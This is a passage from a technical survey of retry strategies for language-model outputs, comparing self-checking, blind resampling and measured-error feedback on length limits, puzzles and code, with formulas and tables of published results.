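Self-checking made the results worse in three of the four puzzles. GPT-4 rejected correct answers, replaced them with wrong ones and ran out of rounds. In graph colouring it accepted 4.2% of correct solutions and 6.5% of wrong ones, so its approval was weak evidence that an answer was wrong. This kind of failure is hard to see in overall accuracy. In Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 accepted only three of the 103 correct plans, but 79.6% of its verdicts were right because most of the plans were wrong and it rejected nearly everything.

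In the Game of 24, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step before giving a verdict cut the false-accept rate to 0.2% and the false-reject rate to 4.3%, and the self-checking loop solved 32% of problems instead of 3%. The checker also wrote 17 times as much text. In graph colouring, the checker still rejected 60% of correct solutions, and the loop solved none of the problems.

Slightly newer models did much better with more careful instructions. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, tested models from 2024 on Blocksworld. Their checking prompt told the model to look up the conditions for each action, decide whether they held, and write down the resulting state. Self-checking raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy from 49.8% to 85.5%, close to the 91.5% it reached with a sound checker. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from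 68.0% to 89.5%.

Most of the gain came from the wording of the checking prompt. On a harder set of Blocksworld problems, Gemini went from about 56% to 79.5% with the full instructions, but only to 57.5% with a prompt that just asked it to verify the plan by reasoning step by step. The remaining mistakes were mostly false accepts, and false rejects were very rare.

False accepts also outnumber false rejects in tests of models from 2026. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one model proposes an answer and a critic model accepts or disputes it. On ARC, a set of puzzles about finding the rule behind coloured grids, the pairing of Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 produced false accepts in 20.2% of cases and false rejects in 1.7%. The critic accepted about half of all wrong answers. For Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash the figure was about 22%. In at least 89% of the judges'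 false accepts on ARC, the judge adopted the proposed rule and reran the worked examples without checking the rule on the test grid.

Using a different model as the checker may help. Lu and colleagues tested 21 models from 2024 and 2025 as checkers and found that they improved results least when checking their own answers and most when checking answers from another model family. One likely reason is that reasoning models already check their work as they write, so a second check by the same model adds little.

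Taking a majority vote among several judges is less dependable. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight models on answers to MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. A judge picked at random accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. A majority vote of nine such calls accepted 95.5% and 53.4%, so voting slightly increased false accepts. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and more votes can't correct an error that most judges share. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same procedure cut false accepts by a quarter. In tests by Bohnet and colleagues, using five votes per check raised accuracy on the harder Blocksworld set from 79.7% to 84.6% but more than doubled the number of model calls.

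Because tasks differ in these ways, a published error rate is a poor substitute for a measurement on the task at hand. The simplest measurement is to read 100 accepted drafts and count how many actually meet the constraint, which directly estimates the share of all accepted drafts that do.

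## Sampling again without feedback

Blind resampling, or sending the same prompt again whenever a draft fails, is the simplest way to retry. It works with any checker that can tell a pass from a fail, even if the checker can't measure the error. The pass rate p from a pilot run gives a first estimate of the number of calls needed, but this estimate can be far too low when some inputs are much harder than others.

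### The arithmetic

Suppose every draft passes with probability p, whatever happened to the drafts before it. One draft fails with probability 1 − p, and n drafts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of n drafts passes is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

The average number of calls follows from the same reasoning. The program always makes the first call. It makes a second only if the first draft fails, which has probability 1 − p, and a third only if two drafts fail, which has probability (1 − p)². With no limit on attempts, the average is

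1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p.

| Pass rate p | Average calls, no limit | Success within 3 drafts | Within 6 | Within 20 | Within 100 | Drafts needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 2 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 57.8% | 82.2% | 99.7% | over 99.9% | 11 |
| 0.08 | 12.5 | 22.1% | 39.4% | 81.1% | over 99.9% | 36 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% | 18.2% | 63.4% | 299 |

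Some tasks take far more drafts than average. At p = 0.08, half of all tasks finish within nine drafts, but about one in twenty needs more than 35. For small p, reaching a 95% chance of success takes roughly 3/p drafts, three times the average.

If the program gives up after N drafts, the sum stops after N terms and the average number of calls falls to (1 − (1 − p)^N)/p. With p = 0.08 and a limit of ten drafts, the average is 7.1 calls instead of 12.5, but 43% of tasks end without a passing draft.

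Since the average number of calls is 1/p, any improvement to the prompt lowers it on every task. Converting a 300-character limit into a word limit, for example, would cut Llama 3's average from 4.2 calls to 1.5. Resampling is useless with software that stores replies and reuses them for repeated prompts, because the program will get the same failed draft every time.

### What resampling preserves

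Stopping at the first passing draft changes the model's output distribution as little as the constraint allows. Let a(y) be the probability that the model answers the prompt with the text y, and p the probability that a draft passes the check. If y passes, the program can return it as the first draft, with probability a(y), as the second draft after one failure, with probability (1 − p)a(y), and so on. These terms add up to a(y)/p, so the loop makes every passing text more likely by the same factor, 1/p, and never returns a failing one. If the model writes one 60-word summary three times as often as another, the loop also returns it three times as often.

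The returned output follows the model's distribution conditioned on passing the check, here called g. Limiting the number of drafts doesn't change the relative probabilities of the passing outputs and only adds a chance of returning no result.

Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, use g as the ideal for any method that must always satisfy a constraint. They measure change from a with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a distribution q is the average of log(q(y)/a(y)) over texts y drawn from q. It is zero when q and a are the same, and it grows as q favours texts that are rare under a.

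For a passing text, a(y) equals p × g(y). Substituting this into the definition gives, for any q that produces only passing texts,

KL(q‖a) = KL(q‖g) + log(1/p).

The first term on the right is never negative, and it is zero only when q is g. So g is closer to the original than any other distribution that always satisfies the constraint, and its distance is log(1/p). In base 2, that is 0.3 bits at p = 0.8 and 3.6 bits at p = 0.08.

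The original distribution here is the model's range of responses to a prompt that already states the constraint, and stating it can change the text more than resampling does. Kim and colleagues had Gemma-2B, a small Google model, write 30-token texts that had to contain the word "amazing". Without an instruction to use it, one text in 435 passed. Asking for the word in the prompt raised the pass rate sharply, but the texts tended to put "amazing" near the beginning and became more alike, with their average similarity in meaning rising from 0.365 to 0.488. For length limits, leaving the target out of the prompt would usually take too many calls, because few drafts would happen to have the right length.

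A program that samples N drafts and keeps the one closest to the target favors drafts near the target, so its results do not follow g. Suppose the target is 60 words, the checker accepts 54 to 66, and 10% of a model's drafts have exactly 60 words, 40% have 64 and the rest have 75. Stopping at the first passing draft gives 60 words in 20% of results and 64 words in 80%, the same one-to-four ratio as in the original drafts. Keeping the closest of three raises the share of 60-word drafts among passing results to 31%, and keeping the closest of ten raises it to 65%. If the 60-word drafts tend to leave out the final sentence, the program will return more summaries that lack it.

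When the checker accepts only an exact count, all passing drafts are equally close, and taking the first one avoids the problem. A program that sends its calls in parallel should fix their order in advance, because the first reply to arrive is likely to be short.

### Testing the formula on published results

Gu and colleagues ran the best test, an experiment comparing several ways of retrying, including measured feedback. In the blind version, the program sent the original prompt again in each of five rounds and kept the best draft so far, which makes six draws counting the first draft. The table compares the success rates with the formula's predictions, using each model's first-draft pass rate as p.

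| Model and task | First draft | Draws allowed | Predicted | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, exact length | 3.2% | 6 | 17.7% | 17.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, exact length | 7.7% | 6 | 38.2% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, exact length | 9.1% | 6 | 43.6% | 30.7% |
| GPT-4, exact length | 15.7% | 16 | 93.5% | 93.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, exact length | 7.7% | 101 | over 99.9% | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maximum length | 91.6% | 101 | over 99.9% | 98.0% |
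| GPT-4, maximum length | 37.2% | 16 | 99.9% | 77.3% |

Three of the four short runs on exact length agree almost perfectly with the formula. The fourth, Llama 3, is 13 points below the formula's prediction, far more than chance would explain with 1,000 articles. GPT-4's match is only partial, because its pass rate of 15.7% implies an average of between four and five retries, while the reported average is 2.6.

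None of the other three rows shows near-certain success. Llama 3.1 still failed on 4.7% of articles after up to 100 retries. Most of its first drafts met an upper word limit, but on 2% of those instructions it failed 101 times in a row. GPT-4 left the largest share unsolved, nearly a quarter of the instructions after 16 draws.

### When some prompts are harder than others

The formula uses the same pass rate for every input, but some inputs are harder than others. One instruction in the maximum-length test was to write a top-ten list in at most 50 words, and Llama 3.1's first answer had 110. A short factual question is much easier to answer within that limit.

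If input i has its own pass rate p_i, the share of inputs solved within n draws is 1 minus the average of (1 − p_i)^n (*More Bang for the Buck*, 2026). This is never higher than 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the average pass rate, because later draws go mostly to the hard inputs.

A modest difference in pass rates between articles is enough to explain Llama 3.1's results. Suppose 90% of the articles have a pass rate of 8.5% and the other 10% have a pass rate of 0.75%, for an average of 7.7%.

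| | One rate for all articles | Two groups | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on first draft | 7.7% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Passed within 6 draws | 38.2% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| Passed within 101 draws | over 99.9% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Average retries | 12.0 | 16.7 | 18.6 |

The 0.75% was chosen to match the reported 95.3%, and other mixtures would fit about as well. But the example shows why the short test looked fine, since the hard articles barely affect the total over six draws but account for almost all the failures over 101. Matching Llama 3's results takes a wider spread of pass rates. If 30% of its articles had a pass rate of 28% and the rest had 1%, then 30% of all the articles would pass within six draws, close to the reported 30.7%.

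Each failure is therefore evidence that the article is hard, even though the drafts don't influence one another. In the two-group example, 87% of the articles that have failed 50 times belong to the hard group. The chance that the next draft passes has dropped from 7.7% to 1.8%, so sending the same prompt again is a poor use of a call.

Solving the last few percent of inputs can take many draws. If every input has the same pass rate of 8%, every eight or nine further draws halve the number of unsolved inputs. But *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that, when enough inputs have pass rates close to zero, the average failure rate falls only as a power of the number of draws, n. If it falls as n^(−α), halving it means multiplying n by 2^(1/α), according to *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026). With α at 0.5, each halving takes four times as many draws in total.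 More draws will never solve an input whose pass rate is exactly zero.

A pilot must sample each input more than once to reveal this spread. Sampling 100 articles once each gives only the average p, while sampling each one six times also shows how many articles fail every time. That is the number needed to choose between drawing more samples and changing the prompt.

### Keeping the closest of several drafts

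Retkowski and Waibel tested a version called sample filtering, in which Llama 3 8B writes several summaries and the program keeps the one closest to the target length. With three summaries, the share within 10% of a 50-word target rose from 79.7% to 98.5%. With a 50-token target, it rose only from 0.8% to 2.1%, because Llama 3 overshot by so much that even the shortest of the three was nearly always too long.

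The results for different numbers of samples show the same effect of uneven difficulty. They come from separate runs, so the first row differs slightly from the figures above.

| Drafts sampled | 50 words | 200 words | 200 words, predicted from a single p | 300 characters | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 28.7% | 28.7% | 24.5% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 95.0% | 43.7% | 49.2% | 40.3% | 1.4% |
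| 4 | 99.4% | 60.0% | 74.2% | 58.8% | 2.6% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 74.2% | 93.3% | 75.8% | 5.4% |

For 200-word summaries, the formula predicts that four drafts will reach 74.2%. In practice it took eight, probably because some transcripts led to summaries that were too short nearly every time.

Resampling usually works much better if you first correct the prompt with unit conversion or target shifting. The next table gives the pass rates with three samples.

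| Real target | One draft, plain prompt | Three drafts, plain | Three drafts, converted | Three drafts, converted and shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 characters | 7.0% | 17.4% | 83.7% | 10.8% |
| 300 characters | 23.8% | 51.3% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| 500 characters | 26.4% | 56.0% | 92.0% | 93.8% |
| 50 tokens | 0.8% | 2.1% | 84.4% | 84.8% |
| 100 tokens | 8.1% | 20.0% | 78.8% | 91.4% |
| 150 tokens | 21.7% | 47.0% | 71.1% | 89.4% |
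| 200 tokens | 24.1% | 54.0% | 49.9% | 87.4% |

At 50 tokens, the plain prompt had a pass rate of 0.8%. Even by the optimistic formula, matching three drafts from the converted prompt would have taken more than 200 drafts from the plain one, which is unrealistic.

The 200-token row shows why a first-draft pass rate isn't enough to choose between prompts. The converted prompt did slightly better than the plain one with one draft, but worse with three. Conversion made the lengths more consistent, but they averaged 169 tokens, below the accepted range of 180 to 220, so a second draft was likely to be too short again. Shifting the request corrected the average, and the pass rate with three samples then reached 87.4%.

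Word targets follow the same pattern. For a 200-word target, three samples gave a pass rate of 53.1% with the plain prompt and 83.2% with the shifted prompt. For a 100-word target, where Llama 3 had no real bias to correct, shifting lowered the three-sample pass rate from 98.6% to 90.1%.

Sample filtering always generates every draft. For a 50-word target, stopping at the first summary within tolerance would give the same 98% pass rate with an average of about 1.25 calls instead of three. The extra calls bring summaries closer to the target within that tolerance, reducing the average deviation from 3.5 words to 1.4. They don't seem to affect quality much. When GPT-4o compared filtered summaries with ordinary ones of similar length, it preferred the filtered ones 50.3% of the time.

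### Code and newer models

Resampling can take few model calls when the first draft passes about half the time. In *Cross-Dialect Generalization Without Retraining*, Rath (2026) had the small model SmolLM2-1.7B write programs in MLIR, a format that compilers use internally. A checker looked for variables that the program used without defining them or with the wrong type. The model could retry up to five times and averaged 1.83 attempts. In the published runs, 109 of 200 first attempts passed this check, and 1/p for that pass rate is also 1.83.

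The agreement is partly luck, because the first attempt used temperature 0 and the retries used 0.8. A black-box user couldn't reproduce the result, because the system blocked tokens that would break the grammar. Passing the check didn't guarantee a valid program. MLIR's verifier accepted about 53% of the final programs, and in a matched comparison the retries raised that share only from 45.5% to 52.0%. Without token blocking, SmolLM2 reached 24.5% with the same number of retries.

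*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), another study of code, gave models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters up to eight attempts at each problem. About half of the total improvement had come by the second attempt, and almost none came after the seventh.

Strong recent models rarely need a retry for simple formats. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), a test of how well models produce random outputs, resampled up to five times if a reply was malformed or otherwise unusable. In its hardest category for formatting, GPT-5.4 never needed a retry, while Llama 3.2 1B needed at least one on 68.6% of calls.

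Claude Sonnet 4.6 was an exception among capable models, needing retries on 10.9% of calls in the text and code category. If every call had the same chance of failing, it would have averaged 1.12 attempts per call. It averaged 1.41, so a call that failed once was likely to fail several more times. *UnpredictaBench* attributes such failures to formatting habits rather than lack of ability. If that is right, a clearer format instruction would probably help more than additional retries.

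Repeated failure is also common when a prompt contains many constraints. Vasileva gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick five attempts at sets of constraints and counted a success if any attempt met them all. If the attempts had been independent, the largest gains in success rate would have been 51 to 54 percentage points. The largest gains she observed were 22 to 24 points, because the models tended to repeat the same failure. Claude Opus 4.6's success rate fell below 50% at three constraints with one attempt and at five constraints with five attempts.

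## Telling the model how far off it was

Blind resampling doesn't use the checker's measurements, so a model that tends to write too much will probably do so again. For text length, sending the draft back with its measured error usually works better than a fresh attempt, and much better with some models. The results are mixed for puzzles and mathematics, and in several tests detailed feedback did no better than asking again.

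### What goes into the retry message

Gu and colleagues set up each retry as a short conversation containing the article with the original instruction, the current draft as the model's reply, and a new user message about the length. If the draft is more than three words off, they give the model its current length and ask it to reach the target exactly by adding details or removing redundant ones. If it is within three words, they ask the model to add or delete the exact number of words needed. With a target of 60 words, a 75-word draft would get the first message, and a 62-word draft would get an instruction to delete two words. They chose the looser wording for large errors to give the model more room to reorganise the text, but they did not compare the two versions.

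Retkowski and Waibel describe their feedback as precise, although the formula for their revision step lists the target length and not the measured one.

The unit of length matters in a retry as much as in the first prompt. Retkowski and Waibel tested a version that converted a character limit into words in the first prompt but used characters in the revision request. For a target of 300 characters, one revision raised the pass rate from 66.2% to 74.8%. The average deviation also rose, from 26 to 41 characters, so some revisions must have ended up far from the target. A second draft from the converted prompt would probably have worked better, since the formula for independent drafts gives about an 89% chance that at least one of two passes. Giving the error in words might avoid the problem, but they did not test that.

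When the error isn't a single number, there are more ways to write the message. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026), a study of Python bugs, sets out five kinds of retry:

- the original prompt, unchanged
- a shortened transcript of the failed attempt
- a lesson about the failure, written by the same model
- a digest that a program extracts from the test results, with the failing tests, the error lines and the files changed
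- the lesson and the digest together

The digest is the closest equivalent to a word count. It needs no extra model call, and it can't contain an invented explanation of the failure.

Repeating the failed output in the feedback can make a model more likely to produce it again. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measured how often small models repeated a failed tool call (a request from the model to another program). Shortening the error message to a category name made no measurable difference, nor did expanding it to name the argument the model should have used. But including a second copy of the failed call in the error message made the models about twice as likely to repeat it. A model needs to see a draft to edit it, but the retry prompt should include the draft only once.

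It also makes sense to tell the model what to do about the error. In *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), models received temporary errors that repeating the same call may resolve. When the error appeared only in the tool's own message, five of six open models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases.

### Latest draft or whole history

Both length studies send only one earlier draft with each retry. Stechly and colleagues instead sent GPT-4 every earlier answer with the feedback on it. Their reasoning was that a model should have as much information as possible, but the cost grows quickly. Suppose the task takes b tokens, and each draft with its feedback takes d. Over n calls, the total input is

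nb + (n − 1)d tokens with the latest draft only, and

nb + d × n(n − 1)/2 tokens with the whole history.

Over 15 calls with a 1,000-token article and 100-token drafts, including only the latest draft in each retry uses 16,400 input tokens, while including all earlier drafts uses 25,500. With a 200-token task and 2,000-token drafts, the totals are 31,000 and 213,000.

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether the history is worth the longer prompt. It removed the earlier conversation from some retries while keeping the current draft and its feedback the same. This changed how often models stopped repeating earlier outputs, but it did not reliably raise the share of tasks they completed, and the effect varied with the model and the task. Since neither option clearly succeeds more often, leaving out the history is a reasonable default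 because it shortens the prompt.

### The effect of the measured error

The cleanest test of measured feedback comes from Gu and colleagues' five-round experiment on exact-length news summaries, which also tested blind resampling. Two other versions showed the model its current draft and the original length instruction. One then asked for a new summary based on that draft, and the other told the model how far the draft was from the target length.

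| Model | First draft | Retries without the error | Retries with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.7% | 40.2% | 93.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.1% | 30.1% | 36.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.2% | 14.1% | 24.6% |

For Llama 3.1, the average miss after five trials was 1.47 words without the error and 0.14 words with it.

These totals imply a success rate for each retry. If every retry succeeds with probability q, the share of articles still unsolved after five trials is 0.923 × (1 − q)^5, where 0.923 is the share of first drafts that failed. For Llama 3.1, q is about 41% with the measured error and 8% without it. The 8% is almost the same as the pass rate of a first draft, so showing the model its own draft helped little unless the message also included the error. Blind resampling, at 38.8%, did about as well as the version without the error.

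The experiment doesn't show which part of the feedback helped. The feedback gives the current length, but it also repeats the target and suggests how to edit the text.

A second experiment allowed many more retries, up to 100 for Llama 3.1 and 15 for GPT-4. The table gives the average number of retries after the first draft, with the final success rate in brackets. The last two tasks for each model had a maximum length instead of an exact one.

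| Model and task | Without the error | With the error |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, news summaries | 17.1 (96.0%) | 2.4 (100%) |
| Llama 3.1, general instructions | 0.9 (95.3%) | 0.1 (100%) |
| Llama 3.1, MT-Bench questions | 3.3 (96.7%) | 0.8 (99.5%) |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 2.5 (91.4%) | 1.0 (98.0%) |
| GPT-4, general instructions | 3.0 (93.6%) | 0.4 (98.2%) |
| GPT-4, MT-Bench questions | 1.8 (78.3%) | 0.1 (99.8%) |

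The average of 2.4 retries for Llama 3.1 agrees well with the first experiment, since a success rate of 41% per retry implies an average of 2.3. Two of the GPT-4 figures look wrong. On general instructions, 62.8% of GPT-4's first drafts were too long, so it must have averaged at least 0.63 retries, but the reported average is 0.4. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, 45.3% were too long, but the reported average is 0.1. The Llama figures are safer to plan with. None of the averages includes the extra calls needed to compare the quality of drafts under Gu and colleagues' acceptance rule.

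Feedback helped Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 much less. Gu and colleagues attribute this to weaker instruction following, but Llama 3's first drafts hit the exact length slightly more often than Llama 3.1's. A model's first-draft pass rate therefore seems to be a poor predictor of how well it can correct a draft.

### Revising towards a range

A tolerance makes revision more useful even for Llama 3. Retkowski and Waibel's results at their usual 10% tolerance allow a fair comparison with blind resampling, because one revision uses as many drafts as two attempts, and five revisions use as many as six attempts.

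| Target | Two blind drafts | One revision | Six blind drafts | Five revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 95.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| 150 words | 75.3% | 92.6% | 92.7% | 99.9% |
| 200 words | 43.7% | 56.5% | 68.8% | 92.8% |
| 300 characters | 40.3% | 50.1% | 69.5% | 92.9% |
| 50 tokens | 1.4% | 8.6% | 4.2% | 63.3% |
| 100 tokens | 14.1% | 43.0% | 31.6% | 93.0% |

Revision did better than blind resampling at every target. The advantage was small for 50-word summaries, which blind resampling handles well, and largest where the model had a strong bias.

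The 50-token target shows why. Llama 3's first drafts missed it by 86 tokens on average. One revision cut the average miss to 25 tokens, still too far off for most summaries to pass. But the next revision started from a much shorter text, and its chance of success rose from 8% to 23%. A fresh draft would have had the original bias and a less than 1% chance of success.

Retkowski and Waibel also combined revision with sampling. In a sampled revision, the model writes three summaries, the program picks the closest, and if that one fails, the model writes three revisions of it. The next table compares this with simpler procedures. The brackets show the average number of calls, assuming the program requests revisions only when no draft has passed.

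| Procedure | 200 words | 300 characters | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draft | 26.8% (1) | 23.8% (1) | 0.8% (1) |
| One draft, then one revision | 57.0% (1.7) | 50.2% (1.8) | 8.6% (2.0) |
| Three drafts | 53.1% (3) | 51.3% (3) | 2.1% (3) |
| Three drafts, then one revision | 74.6% (3.5) | 71.4% (3.5) | 14.1% (4.0) |
| Three drafts, then three revisions | 87.8% (4.4) | 84.3% (4.5) | 26.9% (5.9) |

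For 200-word summaries, a single draft with one revision did slightly better than three drafts and used a little over half as many calls. For 50-word summaries, one revision raised the pass rate from 79.7% to 97.6%, with an average of 1.2 calls.

### How well newer models follow a correction

Jiang, Liu and colleagues asked 19 models, including several from 2026, to write texts that had an exact word count and contained certain words or phrases. After each failed draft, they told the model the current and target word counts, how many words to add or delete, and any missing phrases. The model could revise up to eight times.

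| Model | Success within eight revisions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 68.5% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 9.6% |

The best models now almost always reach an exact count when given measured feedback. Further down the table, neither size nor age predicts the result. Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, beat several much newer systems. Llama 3.1 had also gained far more from feedback than Qwen 2.5 in Gu and colleagues' experiment, so the difference between these model families probably isn't specific to one study.

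When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B revised the same drafts, all written by Qwen, Llama succeeded on 84.6% and Qwen on 15.8%, so better first drafts don't explain the gap.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues then gave models fixed texts and varied the requested change in length. When they asked Qwen3 30B-A3B for anything from 10 words fewer to 20 words more, the median change was zero. Qwen3 32B sometimes deleted too many words and added too few. Gemma 2 9B's median change was close to the request, but it completed only 29.6% of the exact-length tasks, probably because many individual edits were still a word or two off.

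A user could run a pilot to measure how much a model changes the length when asked for a specific change. If a model asked to delete 15 words typically deletes 11, asking it to delete 20 might bring the cut closer to 15, by the same logic as target shifting, though no study cited here tests this. If the model leaves the length unchanged whatever the request, blind resampling or a different model is a better choice.

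### Puzzles and mathematics

The strongest evidence against detailed feedback comes from Stechly and colleagues' puzzle experiments with GPT-4. In the runs with a sound checker, they compared blind resampling with up to 15 rounds of feedback. The feedback was a bare statement that the answer was wrong, a description of the first error, or a list of all errors.

| Puzzle | 15 blind samples | 25 blind samples | "Wrong" only | First error | All errors |
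|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 28% | 42% | 36% | 38% | not tested |
| Graph colouring | 40% | 44% | 38% | 37% | 34% |
| Blocksworld | 68% | 72% | 60% | 87% | 83% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 9% | 14% | 10% | 8% | 6% |

In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, 15 blind samples did as well as 15 rounds of feedback. In the Game of 24, blind sampling scored ten points lower than detailed feedback, but with 100 problems the standard error of that difference is about seven points. Detailed feedback clearly helped only in Blocksworld, where the model solved 87% of problems when told its first error, compared with 68% with blind sampling and 60% when told only that its answer was wrong. Listing all the errors never helped more than describing the first.

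Blind resampling with 25 samples had the best result in the other three puzzles. The comparison is less uneven than it looks, because the feedback prompts included the whole history and grew longer each round.

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how much nearly ideal feedback could improve a model's answers. GPT-4.1 mini, given the correct answer to each problem and the full solution where available, wrote advice on each failed attempt without revealing the answer. Five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4, attempted nine sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge over up to ten rounds.

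Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, even the best models stayed 15–25% below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the feedback. On GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, the gap was 3–8%. o4-mini classified Claude 3.7 Sonnet's remaining errors in four of the sets and attributed 63% to 100% of them to a failure to use clear and accurate advice, depending on the set and on whether extended thinking was on. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to one or two wrong options.

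Adding randomness by raising the temperature by 0.15 in each round barely improved accuracy. Sampling 25 answers in each round and discarding those that had already failed worked better, but the models still fell short of the ceiling.

With ten rounds in each case, Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME problems when it got detailed advice, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. This seems to contradict Stechly and colleagues, but the detailed advice drew on a worked solution, which an ordinary checker does not have.

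Findings from other studies also conflict on the value of detail. In *GraphInstruct* (2026), GPT-4o-mini generated graphs to a specification over three rounds. A pass-or-fail signal produced three-quarters of the total gain over retrying without a check, and full details of each broken constraint produced much of the rest. But in *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026), where models planned the actions of physical systems, they did much worse when told only that an error had occurred than when given informative feedback. GPT-5 succeeded on 87.9% of tasks with the full feedback system.

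Some recent results that favour resampling come from studies that gave the model no measured error, so they provide little evidence about a loop that counts words. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) finds that Self-Refine and Reflexion, two methods in which a model criticises its own work, perform worse than repeated sampling with the same number of tokens for models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, compared revision with sampling on mathematics using equal compute. Their main model had no outside check on its answers, and 49% of first revisions reproduced the draft word for word. Their method started a fresh attempt whenever that happened. It matched plain sampling with a majority vote on three of five benchmarks and trailed by up to 7.3 points on the others.

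### When feedback is worth the call

Feedback may help more when the error is a number, or something equally specific, that the model can act on with a small edit, and less when the model has to rethink the whole draft. This hypothesis would explain much of the disagreement, and the cases with a blind comparison can test it. The second column is a judgment about each task, not a measurement.

| Task and model | Can a small edit fix it? | Blind resampling | Detailed feedback |
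|---|---|---|---|
| Exact word count, Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 38.8% | 93.3% |
| Exact word count, Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 17.7% | 24.6% |
| Blocksworld, GPT-4 | Often | 68% | 87% |
| Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 | Often | 9% | 8% |
| Graph colouring, GPT-4 | Sometimes | 40% | 37% |
| Game of 24, GPT-4 | Rarely | 28% | 38% |

Word counts suit this kind of feedback because the model can delete three words and leave the rest of a summary intact. Blocksworld also suits it. The feedback identifies the first impossible action and the condition it fails to meet, and the model can often insert the missing step. Graph colouring is less well suited, because changing one point's colour may create a new clash elsewhere. So is the Game of 24, where the feedback might be that an expression equals 12, but reaching 24 usually takes a different expression.

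Mystery Blocksworld doesn't fit the hypothesis. It has the same logic as Blocksworld, so the same small repairs would work, but GPT-4 could not use the feedback once the actions had misleading names. Qwen 2.5's small gain on word counts is similar evidence. The hypothesis therefore also needs to require that the model can carry out the edit.

In *Compiler Generated Feedback for Large Language Models*, Grubisic, Cummins and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to choose the steps a compiler should use to shrink a program. Their feedback included the true number of instructions in the compiled program, next to the model's prediction. One round of feedback increased the saving over the compiler's standard setting from 2.87% to 3.4%. But with the same number of attempts, drawing fresh samples at temperature 1 did better from the second attempt onwards. The feedback was numerical,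 but it didn't show which compiler steps to change.

*RubricRefine* (2026) reports the opposite result for programs that call external tools. One repair round with targeted feedback improved results more than generating four additional samples and scoring them against the same list of requirements. This fits the hypothesis if most of the faults were confined to a few lines.

In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, Zhang and Kothari (2026) gave four models up to ten attempts at 32 hard programming problems and broke down the repairs by type of error. The models fixed 88% of compile errors in Java and 83% of runtime errors in Python, but only about 35% of wrong answers and 20% of programs that were too slow. A compile error usually points to a particular line, while a slow program often needs a new algorithm. However, the models fixed only four of 17 runtime errors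 in Java.

The study's measure probably exaggerates the difference, because it counts an error as fixed if the next version passes more test cases. A program that doesn't compile passes none, so almost any working version counts as an improvement, while one slow program already passed 99.56% of its tests, leaving little room for improvement. The study also didn't test retries without feedback, so some of these repairs might have come from a fresh attempt anyway. Evidence on JSON has the same problem, because every retry in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) included the validation error.

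A user can find out whether feedback beats resampling on a particular task with about 100 failed drafts. The program retries each draft twice, once with the original prompt and once with measured feedback, and compares the pass rates. If feedback fixes 40 drafts and resampling fixes 10, feedback is clearly better, but a difference of 14 to 10 could be chance. The test should also record how far off the failed retries are, because pass rates don't show partial improvement. Llama 3's first revisions at 50 tokens rarely passed but still removed most of the error.

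## Deciding which draft to carry into the next round

After a failed retry, the program has at least two drafts, the one it sent to the model and the one the model returned. It can next send the newest draft, send the draft that has come closest to meeting the constraint, or accept the new draft with a probability that depends on how the two compare. Gu and colleagues chose probabilistic acceptance and justified it with a classic statistical algorithm. Their loop works well in practice, but the justification is unsound, and there is little evidence that the acceptance rule contributes to the results.

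### Newest or closest

A revision can be worse than the draft it came from. Suppose the target is 60 words and three successive drafts have 75, 63 and 52. A program that always revises the newest draft would continue from the 52-word draft, while one that keeps the draft closest to the target would revise the 63-word draft again.

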